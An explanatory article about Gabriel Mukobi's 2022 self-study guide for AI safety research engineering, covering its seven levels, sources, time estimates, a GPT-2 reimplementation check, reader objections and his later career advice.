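# Gabriel Mukobi's "Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering": the guide, its advice and its use

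## What the guide is, who wrote it and what it was based on

*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) is a free career guide that Gabriel Mukobi wrote as a student at Stanford University. It sets out a course of self-study for people who want engineering jobs in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Readers may start without knowing how to program, and by the end they should be able to do the work of a paid research engineer and perhaps some original research. The course has seven levels, an idea Mukobi took from role-playing games, and runs from introductory readings on AI risk to the reader's own experiments.

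Mukobi posted the guide on 2 September 2022 to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and to the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Both posts link to a Google Docs version with nicer formatting. He kept editing the guide as comments came in, so the current text differs a little from the original. For instance, he added two courses on renting computing power in the cloud after a reader pointed out that the guide didn't cover it. He also removed Ludwig Wittgenstein from the acknowledgements. He had thanked a commenter whose Google account used that name, not recognising it as the philosopher's.

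### The job

A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments of a machine-learning research team, while a research scientist mainly chooses the research questions and leads the projects. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) describes the difference as it stood when Mukobi was writing. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Rogers-Smith borrows a scheme from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, which separates research "leads" from research "contributors". Leads add value by picking good projects, and need strong research taste, meaning the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. Contributors add value by carrying projects out quickly. They need to be strong programmers, but need only moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment.

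DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made this split in its job titles, requiring a PhD of its Research Scientists but not of its Research Engineers. Either could lead a project after persuading a manager that it was worth doing, but DeepMind expected only the scientists to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other large AI companies with safety teams, didn't make this distinction in their titles. Rogers-Smith thought the boundary was dissolving there because these companies cared less about PhDs as a credential and their research relied more on engineering ever larger models than on novel research directions.

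That second reason also helps to explain why safety groups wanted engineers in 2021 and 2022. Much of their work was empirical, meaning experiments on existing machine-learning models rather than theory or policy, and experiments on large models need a lot of software. A big neural network may not fit on a single GPU, the type of chip that does the computing, so somebody has to write the framework that lets researchers work with it. A tangled codebase also slows down every experiment that runs on it. Rogers-Smith mentions both problems as work for strong software engineers, some of whom would need no background in machine learning. He quotes Anthropic's view that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." Andy Jones of Anthropic had published a post titled "AI safety needs great engineers" in 2021, and DeepMind was advertising for its alignment teams. These employers were describing their own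 needs in order to recruit, so their statements are decent evidence that the jobs existed but weaker evidence of how many there were.

Engineering was a more obvious way in for an undergraduate who could code well, because it did not require a PhD. Most people who led research projects had doctorates, even at organisations that did not insist on them, though in April 2022 Rogers-Smith could name ten people who led research without one and seemed to him clearly worth funding. Theoretical research also offered few junior posts, and he knew of only one organisation hiring people to carry out theoretical projects that others had designed.

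At least one of these employers has since moved further in the same direction. In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarises, Shah says the bottleneck on his team at Google DeepMind is implementation rather than ideas. Adding a safety feature to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, means working around hundreds of interacting constraints, so the team now wants more software engineering relative to machine-learning research, though research taste still counts. Engineering inside a large product is fairly different from the small, self-contained experiments that a person can run at home while working through a guide.

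Mukobi's guide drew on two training programmes from this period. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was an intensive coding course from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Redwood covered the costs, admission was competitive, and the second round took place in the summer of 2022. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a seminar programme from EA Cambridge, a student-oriented group. Its reading list covered the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people in most kinds of intellectual work) and research that might reduce them.

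### Mukobi

Mukobi started at Stanford in 2018 and studied computer science. According to a profile from his undergraduate years, he was co-president of the university's effective altruism group and was starting a club, Stanford AI Alignment, out of it. He posted a long plan for the club in July 2022, two months before the guide. He wrote the guide partly to sort out his own career and partly to work out how he would support other students through the club. He was not a research engineer at the time, but he planned to become one.

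He stayed at Stanford for a master's degree and continued to lead the club. According to his website, by May 2024 he was a research fellow at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and was about to begin a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. By then he was working on technical AI governance, which he defines as AI research and technical policy analysis that improves society's capacity to govern and regulate advanced AI. His EA Forum profile still listed him as a PhD student in April 2025, and in November 2025 his LessWrong profile read only "Technical AI governance researcher".

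His publications fit that description. With Juan-Pablo Rivera, Anka Reuel and others, he built a wargame simulation to measure whether language models would escalate conflicts when making military and diplomatic decisions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) turned the work into a policy brief. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper on whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, under his name. He and many others co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey for technical researchers and funders who want to contribute to the area.

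Mukobi's career is not a test of the guide, because he was four years into a computer-science education when he wrote it and had not followed the path from zero that it describes. He also ended up doing something slightly different from what he had planned. His later papers do include original experiments on language models, the kind of work he put at the top level, but his case offers little evidence beyond that.

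### Where the advice came from

Mukobi says he mostly distilled the guide from other career guides and conversations with people working in AI safety. He lists Rogers-Smith's guide, MLAB's second round with its public code repository, and talks with "various" research engineers and scientists among his sources. Six people reviewed the draft, including Peter Chatain, who later wrote a workshop paper with Mukobi.

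Mukobi's debt to Rogers-Smith is clear in places. The four resources he recommends on how to implement papers all appear in Rogers-Smith's list for the same task: Richard Ngo's advice on replication, a guide to machine-learning engineering from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, a blog post about reproducing a reinforcement-learning paper, and Andrej Karpathy's recipe for training neural networks. Rogers-Smith also quotes a Redwood staff member saying that anyone who can implement a transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) should probably already be talking to Redwood. Mukobi makes writing a transformer from scratch a goal of his fifth level, and says he believes Redwood looks for this skill.

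The exercise itself has a closer connection to MLAB. The LessWrong version of *Levelling Up* recommends a set of MLAB materials for building transformers. Mukobi had "refactored" these materials himself, meaning he had reorganised the code without changing what it does.

Rogers-Smith also compiled his guide from other people's advice. He writes that he "straight-up copied stuff" from seven people, including the researcher Neel Nanda, and warns, "I'll probably be wrong but I might be helpful." Both guides draw on what a fairly small circle of researchers and employers believed in 2022, so where they agree, they are not independent evidence. Those beliefs are still useful because the circle included people who did the hiring.

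Mukobi spoke to scientists or engineers from seven organisations, including Redwood, Anthropic and DeepMind. He reports that they all valued the ability to read a recent paper and efficiently write code for its method. Nothing else in the guide has the same unanimous backing, though he doesn't say how many interviews he did or record what he asked.

Mukobi also differs from Rogers-Smith on the order of study. Rogers-Smith wrote for people who already knew the arguments for working on alignment, and suggested taking AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar after learning basic deep learning. Mukobi suggests the same curriculum at Level 1, before any programming, so that newcomers can find out early whether the arguments persuade them.

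Mukobi describes his confidence in the guide as "mid-to-high". He expected it to be "a very solid way" to prepare, though not the perfect one. He admits that he had not done all the steps himself and had "just seen them recommended", so his rough ranking of the courses by quality within each category must rest on reputation for some of them.

### Format and hours

Each level opens with an objective that briefly describes what a person can do by the end of it. Some levels then have a paragraph on why the topic matters or why it comes at that point in the guide. Each level next lists goals, which are concrete tasks a learner can check off, and then resources such as courses, lectures, articles and code. The resources are sorted into categories in the order Mukobi thinks people should study them.

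The categories carry instructions such as "Choose 1-2" because the resources overlap and Mukobi wants people to choose among them. In Level 2, on software engineering, someone who takes the minimum from each of the six categories will use seven of the 19 resources, not counting optional extras. Students whose university teaches a good class on a topic should consider taking that instead.

Mukobi estimates that each level takes 100 to 200 hours of focused work or more, split about evenly between reading or watching and building or testing, with more building in the later levels. At that rate, the seven levels take 700 to 1,400 hours, which is about 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week, or four to eight months full-time at 40 hours a week. Mukobi expects people with experience to need less time and people who go deep into a topic to need more.

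He calls this a very rough estimate, and it is probably low. He later added the words "at least" before "100-200 hours" in response to a comment on LessWrong. He explained there that he had been thinking of an efficient route through the most useful part of the material, with more left to learn afterwards.

The time estimate for the sixth level looks the least reliable. The level's main task is to reimplement five or more papers by writing code for each paper's central method and checking its key results. Mukobi originally allowed 10 to 20 hours per paper, so five papers would take 50 to 100 hours, which matches the half of the level's 100 to 200 hours meant for building. He later withdrew the per-paper figure as probably too low, after a reader compared it with DeepMind's rough hiring test, which allowed "a few hundred hours" to reproduce one typical paper. At 300 hours each, five papers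 would take 1,500 hours, more than the 1,400 hours he gives as his upper estimate for all seven levels together. Few learners will need that long, because checking key results takes less work than a full reproduction and some papers are far simpler than others. But the guide could still take more than 1,400 hours to complete, which matters to anyone planning their finances around it.

### Scope

The guide explains how to acquire the skills of a research engineer. Mukobi assumes that readers are interested in the job, though he thinks working through the material is a good way to find out whether it suits them. He gives little general career advice and refers readers to other guides for it. Rogers-Smith, by contrast, discusses at length whether to do a PhD and how to choose between theoretical and empirical work.

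A commenter on LessWrong pointed out another limit by asking whether the guide was about doing engineering for a company that already has a research agenda, rather than about finding a better research direction than everyone else's. Mukobi replied, "Mostly, yes, that's right." The exception was Level 7, where he suggests material on forming one's own view of the field and coming up with new directions. He thought many people could get hired as research engineers before studying that material, and that some of them might find better research directions on the job.

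## The seven levels and the risks the guide warns of

The seven levels of *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* start with background that any beginner would need. The work gets much harder at Level 4, where learners begin to write their own versions of code that software libraries normally provide.

### Levels 1 to 3: safety, programming and machine learning

Level 1 covers AI safety fundamentals. By the end, learners should know the basic arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or some similarly permanent disaster), a few ways of forecasting AI progress, and the main directions of alignment research. They should also have an opinion on how convincing the arguments are. The goals are to finish an introductory reading group, write a reflection on a safety topic and get feedback on it, and then decide whether to continue with research engineering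 or try theory, policy or another field. The reading options include AGI Safety Fundamentals and Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*. This level comes first so that people can test their interest early, but Mukobi writes that it "kind of happens all the time" and that learners should keep returning to the readings.

Level 2 covers software engineering, up to the standard of an introductory university course in Python. Mukobi chose Python because people write almost all machine-learning code in it and beginners find it fairly easy. He suggests courses such as Harvard's *CS50's Introduction to Programming with Python*. Learners solve basic algorithmic problems and get to know NumPy, a library for calculating with large arrays of numbers. They also pick up working habits that a programming course may skip. They put a personal project on GitHub using Git, a program that records each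 version of the code so that several people can work on it and undo mistakes. They also write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether one piece of code gives the expected answer. Testing comes up again, in a harder form, at Level 5.

At Level 3, machine learning, the main practical goal is to train and evaluate a simple neural network. Mukobi suggests MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The learner writes code that turns the 784 pixels of an image into ten scores, one for each digit. The network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start random, so its first scores are useless. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the learner tests the network on images not used in training. This is a classification task, because the answer is one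 of a fixed set of categories. Mukobi's alternative is a regression task, where the answer is a quantity such as the price of a house.

Level 3 also contains most of the guide's mathematics: calculus, probability and linear algebra, with resources that range from 3Blue1Brown's animated videos to full MIT courses. Mukobi includes it because he considers machine learning "basically applied statistics and multivariable calculus". He adds that modern libraries do the calculus automatically, so many engineers could stop after the first few sections of each course and come back if a later paper requires more. He also suggests that anyone who finds the mathematics really interesting might be better suited to theoretical alignment research.

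### Level 4: deep learning

At Level 4, learners should study neural networks more closely through at least one subfield, such as language, computer vision or reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results). They should be able to describe a range of network designs in moderate detail and complete one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each, which begin a portfolio they can show others. Mukobi gives no separate reason for this level, but its most distinctive goal clearly follows from Level 3. Learners write automatic differentiation, backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent "from scratch", having relied on a library for all three at the previous level.

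A network with a single weight can show what they do. Suppose it multiplies its input by the weight *w*, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With *w* = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so increasing *w* will reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* in the direction opposite to the gradient, by a small fraction of the gradient's size. With a fraction of 0.1, *w* rises to 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64.

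A real network has millions of weights and a long chain of operations between the input and the loss. An automatic differentiation program records each operation as it happens, along with the rule for its derivative. Backpropagation then works backwards through the record, using the chain rule from calculus to multiply the derivatives together and get a gradient for every weight. Stochastic gradient descent is called "stochastic" because each step uses a small random batch of the data, since using all of it every time would be too slow.

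The resources for this include micrograd, Andrej Karpathy's tiny version of such a program, and MiniTorch, in which the learner rebuilds the core of PyTorch, the library many researchers use. Few engineers would write these parts in an ordinary job. The best argument for the exercise is probably that doing it once makes it easier to work out why a network is failing to learn.

### Level 5: transformers

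Mukobi gave transformers their own level because in 2022 they already produced the best results on most deep-learning benchmarks, and safety groups that experimented on current models worked almost entirely with them. That reason still holds. Learners begin by trying out existing models and noting what the models can and cannot do. They then take notes on how the design works, using explanations such as Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer*.

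The next goal is to fine-tune a pre-trained transformer. Someone else has already trained the model on a large amount of text, and the learner downloads its weights through Transformers, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. The learner then trains the model a little further on a smaller dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, until it classifies new reviews well. This takes far less data and computing power than training a model from random weights.

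Finally, learners write a transformer, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or Google's BERT. They test it by loading published weights and checking that it either gives the same results as the reference model or can "generate interesting outputs". The second test is much easier to pass, because code with a small mistake can still produce interesting text.

### The GPT-2 test in detail

*Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, a blog post by a programmer working in PyTorch, goes through nearly the same exercise with the smallest GPT-2 model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. It looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds another list that encodes the token's position. These numbers then pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds its output to the numbers instead of replacing them.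 The model finally converts the numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token that might come next.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and for every token each head calculates three lists of 64 numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, adding up the products and dividing by 8 (the square root of 64). The code then excludes scores for later tokens, since the model must not use words it has yet to predict. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. As a formula, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√64)V.

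It is easy to make a small mistake in one of these steps without causing an error message. So the blogger uses Neel Nanda's working copy of GPT-2 as a reference, loads its weights into the new code one component at a time, and feeds both versions the same numbers, derived from the sentence "I live in France, and I speak". The reference model continues this sentence with "French". All the outputs match to within a small tolerance for the normalisation layer, the two kinds of embedding and the attention layer.

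Professionals do something very similar. Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, a manual for programmers who add models to the company's library, sets a tolerance of 0.001 for differences from the original. It recommends comparing intermediate results from the first layer onwards, so that a programmer can see where the two versions part. The common causes of a mismatch are a missing layer, a wrong offset in the position numbers, separate input and output embeddings where the original shares one matrix, and dropout left on. (Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it makes the outputs vary from run to run.)

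The last part of the blogger's check is weaker than it looks. The line meant to test the feed-forward network mistakenly calls the attention layer again. The blogger then loads all the weights, gives the model a paragraph about a snooker tournament and has it write 100 more tokens, always picking the highest-scoring token. The text is grammatical but soon repeats itself. The reference model then writes 100 tokens and repeats itself in the same way. However, the code never resets the text, so the reference model is continuing what the blogger's model has just written, rather than continuing the original paragraph independently.

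This comparison also does not show a small deviation. The feed-forward network uses a function called GELU, which the blogger's code computes exactly and OpenAI's original approximates. The two versions differ by less than 0.001 at any point, which will rarely change the highest-scoring token. Comparing all 50,257 scores on the same input would be a better test, and it takes only a few lines of code.

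When the scores match, the learner has strong evidence that the forward pass (the calculation from input to prediction) is right, including the order of the layers, the scaling and the blocking of later tokens. The evidence covers only the inputs tried, and a nine-token sentence uses very few of GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

A match is almost no evidence of whether the learner can train a model. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* leaves the data pipeline, the loss, the optimiser and the training loop for a later post. The blogger expects any trouble in training to come from the optimisation or the data, since the forward pass has been checked against a good reference. That seems a little optimistic, because the code draws the starting weights for attention from a range about 50 times wider than it uses for the embeddings, which would probably make training unstable. The test cannot detect this problem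 because loading the published weights overwrites the starting values.

Even when training runs smoothly, the resulting model may be disappointing. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes a blogger's attempts to match OpenAI's models. The blogger's code runs OpenAI's weights successfully, and the blogger has used a similar design to train more than a dozen models. Three were slightly better than OpenAI's small model at predicting ordinary web text. The blogger then trained all the models further on examples of instructions and answers, and had GPT-5.5 mark their replies out of 100. OpenAI's small model averaged 26.73 and the blogger's best averaged 20.71, although OpenAI's has about 124 million weights and the blogger's have 163 million. The blogger suspects the quality of the training data or the amount of training, but had not found the cause by July 2026. Research engineers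 face questions like this constantly, and passing the Level 5 test does little to prepare them.

### Levels 6 and 7: papers and original experiments

Level 6 fills some of that gap, because many papers require the learner to train something. Its objective is to read a recent paper and efficiently implement the core technique, to check the results or build on them. Learners first study how to read computer-science papers, for example with S. Keshav's *How to Read a Paper*, and how to implement them. They then reimplement the key contribution of at least five papers and evaluate the key results. Mukobi includes the level because the organisations he consulted saw this skill both as a sign of a strong candidate and as practice for the job.

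Limiting the task to a paper's "key contribution" keeps it manageable. One suggested paper is OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences, in which people compare pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour. The researchers train one network to predict which clip people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for training the system. A learner would need to write both parts and show that the system learns the intended behaviour in one simple setting. Other suggestions cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and robustness (whether a model still works when its inputs change), and Mukobi encourages people to look beyond his list.

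Mukobi tells readers who complete Level 6, "You're pretty damn employable now," and says they should consider applying for research engineering jobs and internships if they haven't already.

The objective of Level 7 is to come up with new research questions and ways to answer them by experiment. Learners explain in writing which research directions suit them, then write at least five concrete questions they might explore. Questions can come from published lists, the future work sections of papers, or learners' own ideas. "How do neural networks generalise?" would be too broad to test, but "Does a small transformer learn addition sooner if it gets twice as many examples?" specifies a model, a change and something to measure.

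The goal of Level 7, the last level, is to conduct some AI safety research and publish or share the results. The resources include Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* and lists of open problems from several researchers. People who do this especially well might consider research scientist jobs, a research residency or a PhD. Mukobi sets no standard for the quality of the research, so finishing the level could mean anything from writing a blog post about a failed experiment to publishing a conference paper.

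### How the levels fit together

Most technical levels rely on the one before. Training a network at Level 3 requires Python, and writing backpropagation at Level 4 requires the chain rule. A transformer contains the same kinds of layers and gradients as the networks in Level 4, and many of the papers in Level 6 start from a working transformer. Level 1 is the exception, since coding doesn't require the arguments about AI risk. Those arguments become important again at Level 7, when learners have to judge which experiments might reduce the risk.

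Learners move from reading to building at roughly Level 4. Levels 2 and 3 already include exercises, but courses set most of the tasks and supply the answers. From Level 4 on, learners choose projects, write larger programs and have to find their own mistakes. By Level 6, they read mostly to help them write code.

Mukobi did not expect anyone to work through the levels strictly in order. He admits in his epilogue that the guide is "kind of fake" because dividing the skills into levels simplifies how people learn. He advises readers to revisit earlier levels often, use resources he doesn't list, and leave a topic when starting something new would help them more. In a comment on the guide, he also imagined people continually returning to safety readings and engineering skills. The levels are probably more useful as a checklist for finding gaps than as a timetable.

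### Mukobi's warnings

The epilogue begins with the danger that safety research will speed up AI capabilities, leaving less time to solve alignment. Mukobi expects most work before Level 6 to do no direct harm, and encourages learners to share it because sharing helps with motivation. From Level 6 on, he advises people who think they may have produced something dangerous to "err on the side of secrecy" and ask a safety researcher they trust. He also suggests that learners make a habit of rating how hazardous their own work is, and compare their judgements of other people's research with those of experienced researchers.

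Level 6 seems a cautious place to draw this line, since learners there mostly rebuild already public methods, and new, possibly dangerous results are more likely at Level 7. The guide could also speed up AI if someone who learns these skills takes a job making models more powerful, a risk Mukobi does not discuss.

Mukobi calls studying alone "extremely difficult" and thinks even people with enough ability have a high chance of failing for lack of support. He recommends finding a mentor, who could be a safety researcher or anyone trustworthy who is good at machine learning, for occasional questions and feedback. He also recommends having a few study partners who meet at least once a week to discuss the material, work on projects and hold each other to their plans. For example, someone might promise to read and take notes on a paper by Monday or pay a partner $20. Finding a mentor may be the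 hardest part of this advice for a beginner with no contacts, and Mukobi does not explain how to do it.

Mukobi suggests that people who make an honest attempt at programming or machine learning and really dislike it look at AI policy and strategy instead.

His other two warnings concern when to specialise. People who commit early to a small niche may get bored, contribute nothing, or lack skills that employers want, so he recommends trying unfamiliar kinds of projects in Levels 3 to 5. He applies the same advice to research engineering itself, because its skills are also useful in theoretical alignment, policy, information security and even operations. The opposite mistake is to keep sampling areas without learning any of them well enough to produce results. He thinks learners should narrow their focus between Levels 6 and 7, and notes that advisers repeatedly tell many PhD students that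 their projects are still too broad. The guide's goals only partly support the advice to explore, because Level 4 requires just one subfield, and a learner who does the minimum could reach Level 6 having tried only language models.

### How the resources have aged

Mukobi predicted that many of his resources would soon be out of date, and said he intended to keep the guide current. The parts that depend on particular products have aged the most. For experiments with existing transformers, the forum versions still recommend GPT-3 in OpenAI's Playground, the image generator DALL·E 2, and Codex, then the name of an OpenAI language model for writing code. A learner who tested only these would get a badly outdated idea of what AI can do. Level 1 also names the 2022 edition of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

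The courses on Python, calculus and backpropagation have lasted much better. GPT-2 was three years old when Mukobi recommended it, and it is still a good exercise because it is small, its weights are public and newer language models share much of its structure. Some parts differ, such as the position encoding, so a learner will need to read further before working on a recent model.

It is unclear whether Mukobi has revised the Google Docs version since 2022. He still recommended the guide in July 2024, listing a version marked "[Public]" in *ML Safety Research Advice*, which he posted as GabeM. That post also recommends resources missing from the forum versions, including ARENA, a taught programme in machine-learning engineering for AI safety with a public curriculum, and a two-hour video on building a GPT model from scratch. Someone starting now could keep the guide's goals and take newer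 materials from the post.

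## What readers, employers and Mukobi himself have said about the path

The best-supported advice in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* is to reimplement papers, the main task of Level 6. Staff at all seven organisations Mukobi consulted saw this as both a sign of a strong candidate and practice for the job.

These people worked with research engineers every day, so they probably knew what a strong applicant looks like, and their testimony is good evidence of what to put in an application. It is weaker evidence of how best to learn, since it is harder to judge from inside a company whether the practice itself makes anyone better. People who can implement papers may do well at work because they were already good engineers. Testing this would require comparing them with similar people who spent the same months on something else, and Mukobi mentions no such comparison. Employers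 also rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

### Two hiring tests

Two employers had published rough tests of their own. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic asks whether the reader could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Jones liked the test because it was close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day. They ran experiments on custom software, in projects with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. DeepMind's test, from a job advertisement a few months before the guide, was whether a candidate could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours.

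Someone reproducing a paper starts with an empty folder and a description that leaves out many details, while someone writing a pull request has to change a large existing codebase without breaking anything. Level 6 directly prepares learners for DeepMind's test, but none of Mukobi's goals requires them to change a large codebase that somebody else wrote. One reader asked whether a pull request that added a safety feature to PyTorch would count towards Level 6, and thought it might take more effort than reimplementing a paper because the new code has to fit into an existing tool. Given Jones's test, it probably should count.

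Both employers were offering only an interview, and skill alone was not enough for either. DeepMind wanted people whose interests matched its own. Jones also asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future and hoped for a nuanced, well-thought-out answer.

Commenters found Jones's standard hard to apply. One pointed out that a person needs to know a library's shortcomings well before they can think of a worthwhile change. Another complained that "great" was too vague. Jones replied that the description was broad on purpose, because several engineers in AI safety had seriously tried to define great software engineering and had focused on details at the expense of the larger picture.

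Jones was also writing for people who could already pass. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining. Jones had planned a second post on how to reach that standard, but found it "a much more difficult topic than I expected". Mukobi attempted it about nine months later.

Jones, replying to a software developer who knew almost no machine learning, thought that someone comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time work before machine learning stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired. Mukobi's Levels 3 to 5 cover roughly the same material in 300 to 600 hours, or about two to four months full-time, which fits Jones's estimate fairly well.

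### Objections and edits

The most important objection came from a LessWrong commenter who hired engineers and would have put Level 1, which covers the arguments about AI risk, fourth or fifth. The commenter was happy to hire people with good machine-learning skills who were rusty on safety, because they could learn safety on the job much more easily than coding. Another commenter, who had received similar advice when starting out, suggested taking the safety readings out of the numbered sequence.

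Mukobi kept Level 1 first so that beginners could test their interest early, but he clarified in the guide that learners should keep returning to the readings. Testing one's interest is a good reason to start with some safety reading, but it doesn't justify spending 100 to 200 hours on it before learning to program. Jones's question about the future suggests that applicants needed a considered view by the time they applied, so they could develop one alongside the technical work.

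A commenter on the EA Forum worked as a machine-learning engineer, but doubted that the big safety organisations would hire someone at that level. They thought the guide included too little calculus, and that 3Blue1Brown's videos probably weren't enough without exercises, so they recommended the exercises on Khan Academy. They also wanted some discrete mathematics, such as sets and logic, because research papers use the notation without explaining it.

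Mukobi quickly accepted suggestions that only required another link. He added the cloud computing courses as optional extras at Level 4, and added a Hugging Face course on reinforcement learning in the same way. The commenters did not persuade him to change the order of the levels.

He was more flexible about how individuals used them. One reader was studying safety, mathematics and deep learning at the same time, and planned to go straight from reinforcement learning to reimplementing papers. Mukobi agreed that people could get hired by specialising in reinforcement learning without transformers, and gave Daniel Ziegler as an example. But he thought this might be changing, because newer reinforcement-learning papers often included a transformer.

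A commenter called Vael found a use for the levels in hiring. Vael had stopped after completing the first three, and before the guide could describe that knowledge only vaguely. With it, Vael could tell applicants that a job required Level 1 and a surface-level grasp of Levels 2 to 4. Mukobi thought this would be hard to standardise but potentially quite useful.

Few commenters described working through the material. One had come to dread the videos in a data analysis course from FreeCodeCamp, a free coding site, but finished the course anyway. The exercises already contained the answers, and the final projects required a linear regression that the videos had never explained. A software engineer using the guide suggested a shared Slack or Discord group, because learning the mathematics took more than watching a few videos.

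The comments are useful for finding gaps, but they provide little evidence of whether the path works, because most commenters had just read the guide or were partway through it, and none reported finishing all seven levels. The reader who called the first four levels "extremely good" was careful to judge only those.

### How long a paper takes

The reader who questioned Mukobi's original figure of 10 to 20 hours per paper also linked to a replication that had taken 220 hours. The reader thought people could be "considerably slower" than Mukobi suggested and still be good enough. Mukobi replied that his figure was "mostly a made-up number".

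Five papers at 220 hours each would take 1,100 hours. Mukobi's upper figure for the whole level is 200 hours, which would allow 40 hours per paper if a learner spent all of it on the papers.

The time a replication takes depends largely on how much of the paper the learner reproduces and on the type of paper. In his reply, Mukobi distinguishes between rewriting the code without training anything, running enough of it to get the most important graph, and trying to repeat almost every result. To test a new training algorithm, a learner has to train models, often several times. A paper that interprets an existing model can be much quicker to replicate, because the learner can download the model and start measuring.

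The 220-hour replication was probably the one that Matthew Rahtz describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), which Mukobi also lists as a resource for Level 6. Rahtz reproduced the work on learning from human preferences that Mukobi suggests to learners. He expected the side project to take three months, but it took eight.

Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took Rahtz four times as long as writing the first version. One bug, in the scaling of rewards and pixel values, took a couple of months to find because the network that predicted human preferences seemed accurate throughout. Training runs could last ten hours, so trying one idea after another wasted days. Rahtz became more productive after starting to think for longer between runs and keep a detailed log of every hypothesis and result.

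Rahtz also discovered late in the project that settings which had seemed to work succeeded only one time in three, so each test from then on needed several runs with different random starting values. The computing cost about $850 in total, which is a good reason to teach learners about the cloud before they reach Level 6.

Reinforcement learning is unusually unstable, so this is probably close to the worst case for a paper on Mukobi's list. At the other extreme, LessWrong user zroe1 estimates that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. That is close to Mukobi's original figure, although checking a result can take less work than writing the method from scratch. Checking results can also be valuable research. While working with one well-received safety paper, zroe1 found that it was "mostly false" and had good statistics only because of a very specific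 evaluation setup.

The evidence on Mukobi's time estimates for the earlier levels is mixed. A newcomer on LessWrong had spent two or three times his estimate on the first two levels and still did not feel comfortable with the material. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes a learner with a full-time job who spent 360 hours over six months on a course that Mukobi lists at Level 4. The learner used half of the six months to study missing prerequisites and half to write the key algorithms. The total is within the 200 to 400 hours Mukobi allows for Levels 3 and 4 together, but the learner still felt "very much a beginner" at the end.

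Rahtz's experience is also relevant to what employers told Mukobi about building skills. After the project, Rahtz felt much better at machine-learning engineering, having learned to recognise common mistakes and work more effectively, but noticed little improvement in research, which had been the aim. Coming up with ideas that were both interesting and practical seemed much harder than implementing them. Rahtz thought that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries might have taught more about this. For people who want to improve at both engineering and research, Rahtz suggests implementing an extension to an interesting paper with clean published code. That would make a good project between Mukobi's Levels 6 and 7.

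### Mukobi's advice in 2024

By July 2024, Mukobi was recommending less study and more research. In career advice he posted as Gabe M, he tells readers to learn the fundamentals through one or two classes, then do many manageable projects with talented collaborators or a good mentor. "Beware of studying too much," he writes, because it is easy to keep taking classes, while real projects teach more practical skills. He still suggests replicating papers, but only their key results.

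He also gives a 12-hour introduction for people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra, with five hours on the basic intuitions of machine learning, three on backpropagation and four on transformers and language models. Levels 3 to 5 of the guide take 25 to 50 times as long to cover the same topics. The introduction is mostly videos and will not teach anyone to debug a network, but it could be enough to start a small project and find out what else to learn.

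Mukobi had also become more relaxed about mathematics. He repeats a remark that deep learning requires only the first chapter of a calculus textbook and the first five pages of a linear algebra textbook. But *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a career post on the EA Forum, calls linear algebra "essential" and recommends at least some probability and calculus. The practical difference may be small, since both posts recommend 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra.

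The 2022 guide told readers to find a mentor but didn't explain how, and a reader of the 2024 post asked about this. Mukobi suggested fellow students and graduate students with similar interests, research fellowships such as MATS and SPAR, local AI safety groups, and writing publicly about the research one wants to do.

This later advice deserves somewhat more weight than the guide where they conflict, because Mukobi had been doing research by then, whereas in 2022 he was mostly passing on recommendations. But he did that research at Stanford, where collaborators are easier to find than for someone studying alone. Structured courses may still suit people who can't get a mentor.

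### Engineering when AI writes the code

Mukobi also predicted in 2024 that machine-learning engineering skills would become less relevant as AI got better at programming. He mentioned a friend without a computer science degree who got into MATS in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments, and did very well. AI tools were also writing a significant fraction of Mukobi's own code. He still thought people needed to understand deep learning to decide which experiments to run.

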